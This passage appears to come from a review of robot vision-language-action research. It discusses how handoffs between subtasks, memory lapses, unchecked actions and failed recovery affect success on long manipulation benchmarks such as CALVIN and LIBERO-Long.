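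Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of the transition notes by removing one kind at a time while keeping the practice by subtask. Task success fell by an average of 39% in relative terms, to about 38%. Notes on the transition between subtasks mattered more than notes on when to call the policy within a subtask. Restoring the starting state therefore seems to contribute a good deal to the gain, but it requires the agent to inspect the scene and make extra movements.

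BATON's largest gains over Harness VLA came on tasks in which the robot opens and closes drawers and microwaves. Harness VLA completed none of those trials, and BATON completed half. On tasks with loosely connected subtasks, Harness VLA scored 75.0% and BATON 87.5%.

Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment on how the way a robot completes one subtask affects the next. Nine grasping policies all completed the first subtask about 95% of the time, but success on the following subtask ranged from 0 to 78%. A test that records only whether the robot holds the object would rate all nine alike, and CALVIN's success tests have the same limitation.

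### Forgotten steps and unchecked actions

Other explanations for failure in long tasks don't include handoffs. In *HELM*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA on 200 episodes of LIBERO-Long, a set of multi-step tasks. Two people labelled all 83 failures, with good agreement.

They attributed 41% of the failures to memory, 33% to unchecked actions and 26% to failed recovery. In a memory failure, the robot's action conflicts with a completed step that is too old to be included in its input, such as when it tries to put away a mug that is already in the cabinet. An unchecked action is impossible or wrong in the current scene. In a failed recovery, the robot makes a mistake and continues without correcting it, which spoils the later steps.

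It isn't clear whether these percentages are shares of all labels or shares of episodes, with each episode counted once under its main label. Each episode can't have been counted under every label it received, because 18% of episodes had more than one, and the three shares would then add up to at least 118% instead of 100%. About 15 episodes had at least two labels, so there were at least 98 labels in total. If the percentages are shares of labels, about 40 of those would be memory labels, and memory would have played a part in nearly half of the failures.

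The labels also don't rule out handoff shift. They identify a safeguard that the policy lacked, while handoff shift describes how the failure arose. If the hand starts a step in an unfamiliar pose and misses its grasp, an annotator could reasonably label that an unchecked action. If an earlier step has pushed the next object out of place, the annotator might label the result a failed recovery. The 83 episodes therefore can't be divided between handoffs and the three labelled causes.

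Memory failures are the most distinct of the three, but they should matter less in CALVIN, where each success brings a new instruction. Even so, OpenVLA's average length in ABC→D rose from 3.02 to 3.41 when Zeng and colleagues added text stating which subgoals were complete. It isn't clear why this helped, but the text may have made it easier to interpret a scene that earlier subtasks had altered. The full HELM system, which also checks actions in advance and retries after failures, reached an average of 3.58. Zeng and colleagues report only averages for CALVIN, so the gain could have come at any position in the chain.

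They also disturbed the robot at a random boundary between steps of LIBERO-Long, either by moving an object by up to 5 cm or by switching the gripper between open and closed. OpenVLA recovered in only 12.3% of these episodes, although it completed 58.4% of undisturbed ones. HELM recovered in 54.2%, but in only 23.1% without its rollback step, in which the robot tries to return to an earlier state before it continues. Rollback gives the robot both a more familiar starting state and another attempt, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. The disturbance is also harsher than most handoffs, because opening the gripper can make the robot drop whatever it is holding.
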